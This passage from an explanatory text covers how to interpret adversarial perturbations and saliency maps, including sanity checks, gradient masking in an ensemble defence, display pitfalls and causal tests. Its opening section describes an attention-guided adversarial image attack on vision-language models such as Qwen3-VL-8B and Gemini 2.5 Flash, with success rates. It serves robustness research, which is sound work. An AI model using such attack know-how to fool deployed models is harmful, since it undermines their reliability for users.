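*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule and compares it with measurements. Kwak, Cao and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of images and target texts and recorded attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. The attack could change only the tenth of the image that originally received the most attention.

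| Part of the image | Average weight before | Average weight after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked tenth | 0.00684 | 0.00345 | −50% |
| Tenth with the next most attention | 0.00174 | 0.00249 | +43% |
| Remaining four fifths | 0.00111 | 0.00142 | +27% |

Given how much weight the attacked tenth lost, the weights everywhere else should rise by about 32% under the rule. Much of the change therefore occurs because the weights must add up to one. Only the departures from 32% need another explanation, and Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that the attack also changed logits outside the attacked region.

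They also attacked random regions that did not overlap the part with the most attention. That part still lost attention, so an object can lose attention even if the attack never touches it. Their maps show each part's share of the total attention on the image, so a map would look the same if attention to every part of the image halved and attention to the text rose.

A shift in attention can still cause an error. Suppose the three parts contribute 4, −2 and −1 points, before weighting, to the correct answer's lead. The lead is 1.2 with the original weights and −0.48 with the new ones, so the shift alone changes the answer. But suppose the attack also changes the first part's contribution from 4 to −1. Restoring the original weights would then give a lead of −1.3, so the answer would still be wrong. The attention map is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to restore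 the original weights while leaving the rest of the attack in place.

Attention maps do help predict where an attack will work. In three open models, Kwak and colleagues found that regions with more attention were generally more sensitive to a small attack step. Their attack, which starts with those regions, succeeded on 49% of images against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 36% for an earlier method that chooses regions at random. But the attack could still work by changing what the model represents at those positions.

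### Testing the heat maps themselves

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

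The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no training.

For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image's structure remains visible. The rank correlation between the map's signed values and those of the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the correlation between absolute values remained much higher. Someone looking only at absolute values could easily mistake a partly random network's map for a trained network's.

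A method can pass these tests and still mislead, as Grad-CAM does in the dog and cat example even though its maps depend on the learned weights. Failing isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. In tasks with several objects, only one of which determines the label, guided backpropagation passed too. An image with a single object may be a poor test because a good explanation and an edge detector can both highlight that object.

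The same idea is behind the test suggested earlier, of whether Menn and colleagues' averaged outlines also appear in untrained networks. Researchers could also run it on networks trained with shuffled labels. If the same shapes appear in these networks, they probably come from the image, the architecture or the attack.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) identified a more basic problem in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. As described earlier, adding the same function to every class score changes the gradients of the scores but not the probabilities. Grad-CAM uses these gradients, so its maps can change too. In the dog and cat example, we could add 8 points to every class's local score on the right by giving all classes the same extra weight on a feature active only there. The original image's "dog" scores would become 6 and 9, and the brightest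 area would move to the right, but the network would give exactly the same probabilities for every image. The difference between the "dog" and "cat" scores would also stay the same, which is another reason to map differences.

The classification loss does not constrain this shared part of the scores, so it is puzzling that ordinary networks have orderly gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also act as a rough model of how images of each class look. In their experiments, training that improved this implicit model made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and weakening it had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear picture may reflect how a class typically looks more than how the network separates it from other classes.

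### A defence with recognisable perturbations

A related mistake is to treat recognisable perturbations as evidence of robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, hypothesised that the two are linked and built a defence around this idea. Their network receives noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Attacks on it produced recognisable images of the target classes. They reported that the network, without adversarial training, achieved accuracies close to or above those of the best existing defences under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

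Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence with its public code and adapted their attacks to its design. They tested 100 images per dataset and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, reported by Fort and Lakshminarayanan | about 72% | about 48% |
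| Retrained defence, no attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Retrained defence, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Retrained defence, adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The original figures came partly from larger models trained for longer, which may explain why the two AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 differ. The fall to 10.9% is far too large to be explained by model size, training time or the small number of test images.

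The defence had seemed robust because of gradient masking. A network masks its gradients if the local slope of the loss is a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples. Suppose the loss rises by 1 between the original image and the edge of the budget, but a ripple of height 0.05 repeats a hundred times along the way. The ripple barely changes the loss, but its slope reaches about 31 times that of the overall rise. At almost half of points, the gradient points back towards the original image. An attack that follows the gradient will often fail even though a successful perturbation is close by.

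Zhang and colleagues traced the masking to the random changes the defence makes to each image and to its rule for combining layers. They plotted the loss around an image and found large spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the randomness fixed. They also tested the original attack by retraining the last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found one in only 60% of cases. Such a test is useful before interpreting an attack's failures, because an attack can fail either because it is weak or because the network is robust.

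One of the perturbations that finally broke the defence, from "cat" to "dog", was clearly interpretable, but others were not. Zhang and colleagues note that ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness. A network can evidently respond to patterns that people recognise and still be easy to fool with small changes.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments suggest that the way an attack represents its perturbation can also produce recognisable shapes, without making the model more robust. When they wrote a perturbation as a sum of patterns at different resolutions, attacks produced recognisable images even on ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP, which have no special protection against attacks.

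Attack papers need checking too. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, Fort discovered a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence. Anyone interpreting a perturbation should measure its size in the same way, since a pattern that exceeds the budget may look clearer only because it is larger.

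### How display choices change a picture

A change of 8/255 is hard to see, so researchers magnify perturbations before printing them. If they stretch each picture to fill the full brightness range, a perturbation whose largest change is 0.001 looks as strong as one whose largest change is 0.03. Researchers can prevent this by printing the scale beside each picture and using the same scale for pictures that readers will compare.

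Enlarging a heat map creates another false impression. Jiang and colleagues smoothly enlarged ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid to the size of the image, as is usual, and this produced the rounded outlines in their maps. Each cell in the grid is 32 pixels wide at image size, while the rectangles in Gupta and colleagues' main test at 2% coverage were only 2 pixels wide. A Grad-CAM map at this resolution cannot separate a rectangle from the object beneath it.

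A colour scale based on absolute values gives the same brightness to a pixel that supports a class and a pixel that opposes it equally strongly. Using a different colour for each sign lets readers tell them apart. Grad-CAM removes negative values before the map is coloured, so its maps contain no evidence against a class. Even a careful colour scale can leave out information. Adebayo and colleagues point out that scaling their maps to lie between −1 and 1 hides a useful property of integrated gradients, whose values add up to the network's output.

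Printed examples are rarely a random sample. Gupta and colleagues show representative examples and do not report how often the bright area moves off the object. If it moved in only 10% of their 500 photographs, they would still have 50 examples to choose from. It would be better to select the images at random before looking at any maps, and to report the share in which the bright area moved.

A single random start can be misleading for similar reasons. Mądry and colleagues' restarts suggest that a shape found from one starting point may be missing from the next. Showing several starts side by side takes little space and lets readers see which details vary and should be ignored. The same applies to repeated heat maps of a single image when a defence adds random noise.

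### Checks that would support a causal claim

Suppose an attack changes a network's answer for a photograph from "horse" to "zebra", and the magnified perturbation seems to contain stripes. A researcher who thinks the stripes caused the error could make five checks.

| Check | What to do | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pattern | Undo the stripes but keep the rest of the perturbation | The answer returns to "horse" |
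| Transplant it | Add only the stripes to other photographs of horses | Many of the answers change to "zebra" |
| Compare it with a random pattern | Add scrambled stripes of the same size in the same places | Far fewer answers change |
| Repeat the attack | Use other random starts and other attacks | The stripes return and have the same effect |
| Test unperturbed inputs | Blur the stripes in ordinary photographs of zebras | The probability of "zebra" falls more than after equal blurring elsewhere |

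Removing one part of an attack can make that part look unimportant if another part is enough to fool the model. If the stripes and a background texture each add 6 points to the score for "zebra", and the attack needs only 5, the model still answers "zebra" after either one is removed. The researcher would have to remove each separately and both together. Transplanting the stripes would show whether they are enough without the texture.

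The result of removing a pattern also depends on what replaces it. Jiang and colleagues tested their carriers by painting the visible part of each one white. Of 1,130 successful attacks, 597 (52.8%) no longer produced the target class. This is much better evidence than the heat maps, but painting the area white removes the background object along with the attack's changes to it, and adds new edges. Restoring the original pixels would remove only the attack's changes. Painting an equally large area elsewhere white would show how much damage any white patch does.

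They also report that whitening lowered the target class's score in 98.3% of 1,163 pictures. This figure is harder to interpret because the white area may have lowered the scores of all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that such tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead, which avoids the problem. The 52.8% figure meets that standard because it measures changes in the answer.

A random pattern is a fair comparison only if its size matches that of the attack. Hu and colleagues matched sizes well by comparing seven shapes that each changed 1,532 pixels, and the X was the most effective. Moving and rotating the X had little effect on the success rate, while widening its lines increased it sharply. The number of changed pixels evidently mattered more than their exact location. That result is more informative about the attack than the heat maps are, and it gives little support to the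 idea that the X works by drawing attention to a particular place.

Trying a different attack matters most when the first one may have been weak, as it was for the ensemble defence. A pattern that appears with only one attack may be a property of that attack, even if it appears from every random start.

Of these checks, only the test on unperturbed inputs concerns what the model uses when nobody attacks it. In the experiment with patterns planted in CIFAR-10, removing the patterns from unattacked images showed how much each network relied on them. The corner pixel in the earlier linear model would fail this test but could pass all the others, because restoring it would weaken the attack, brightening it in other images would raise their scores, and every attack would change it.
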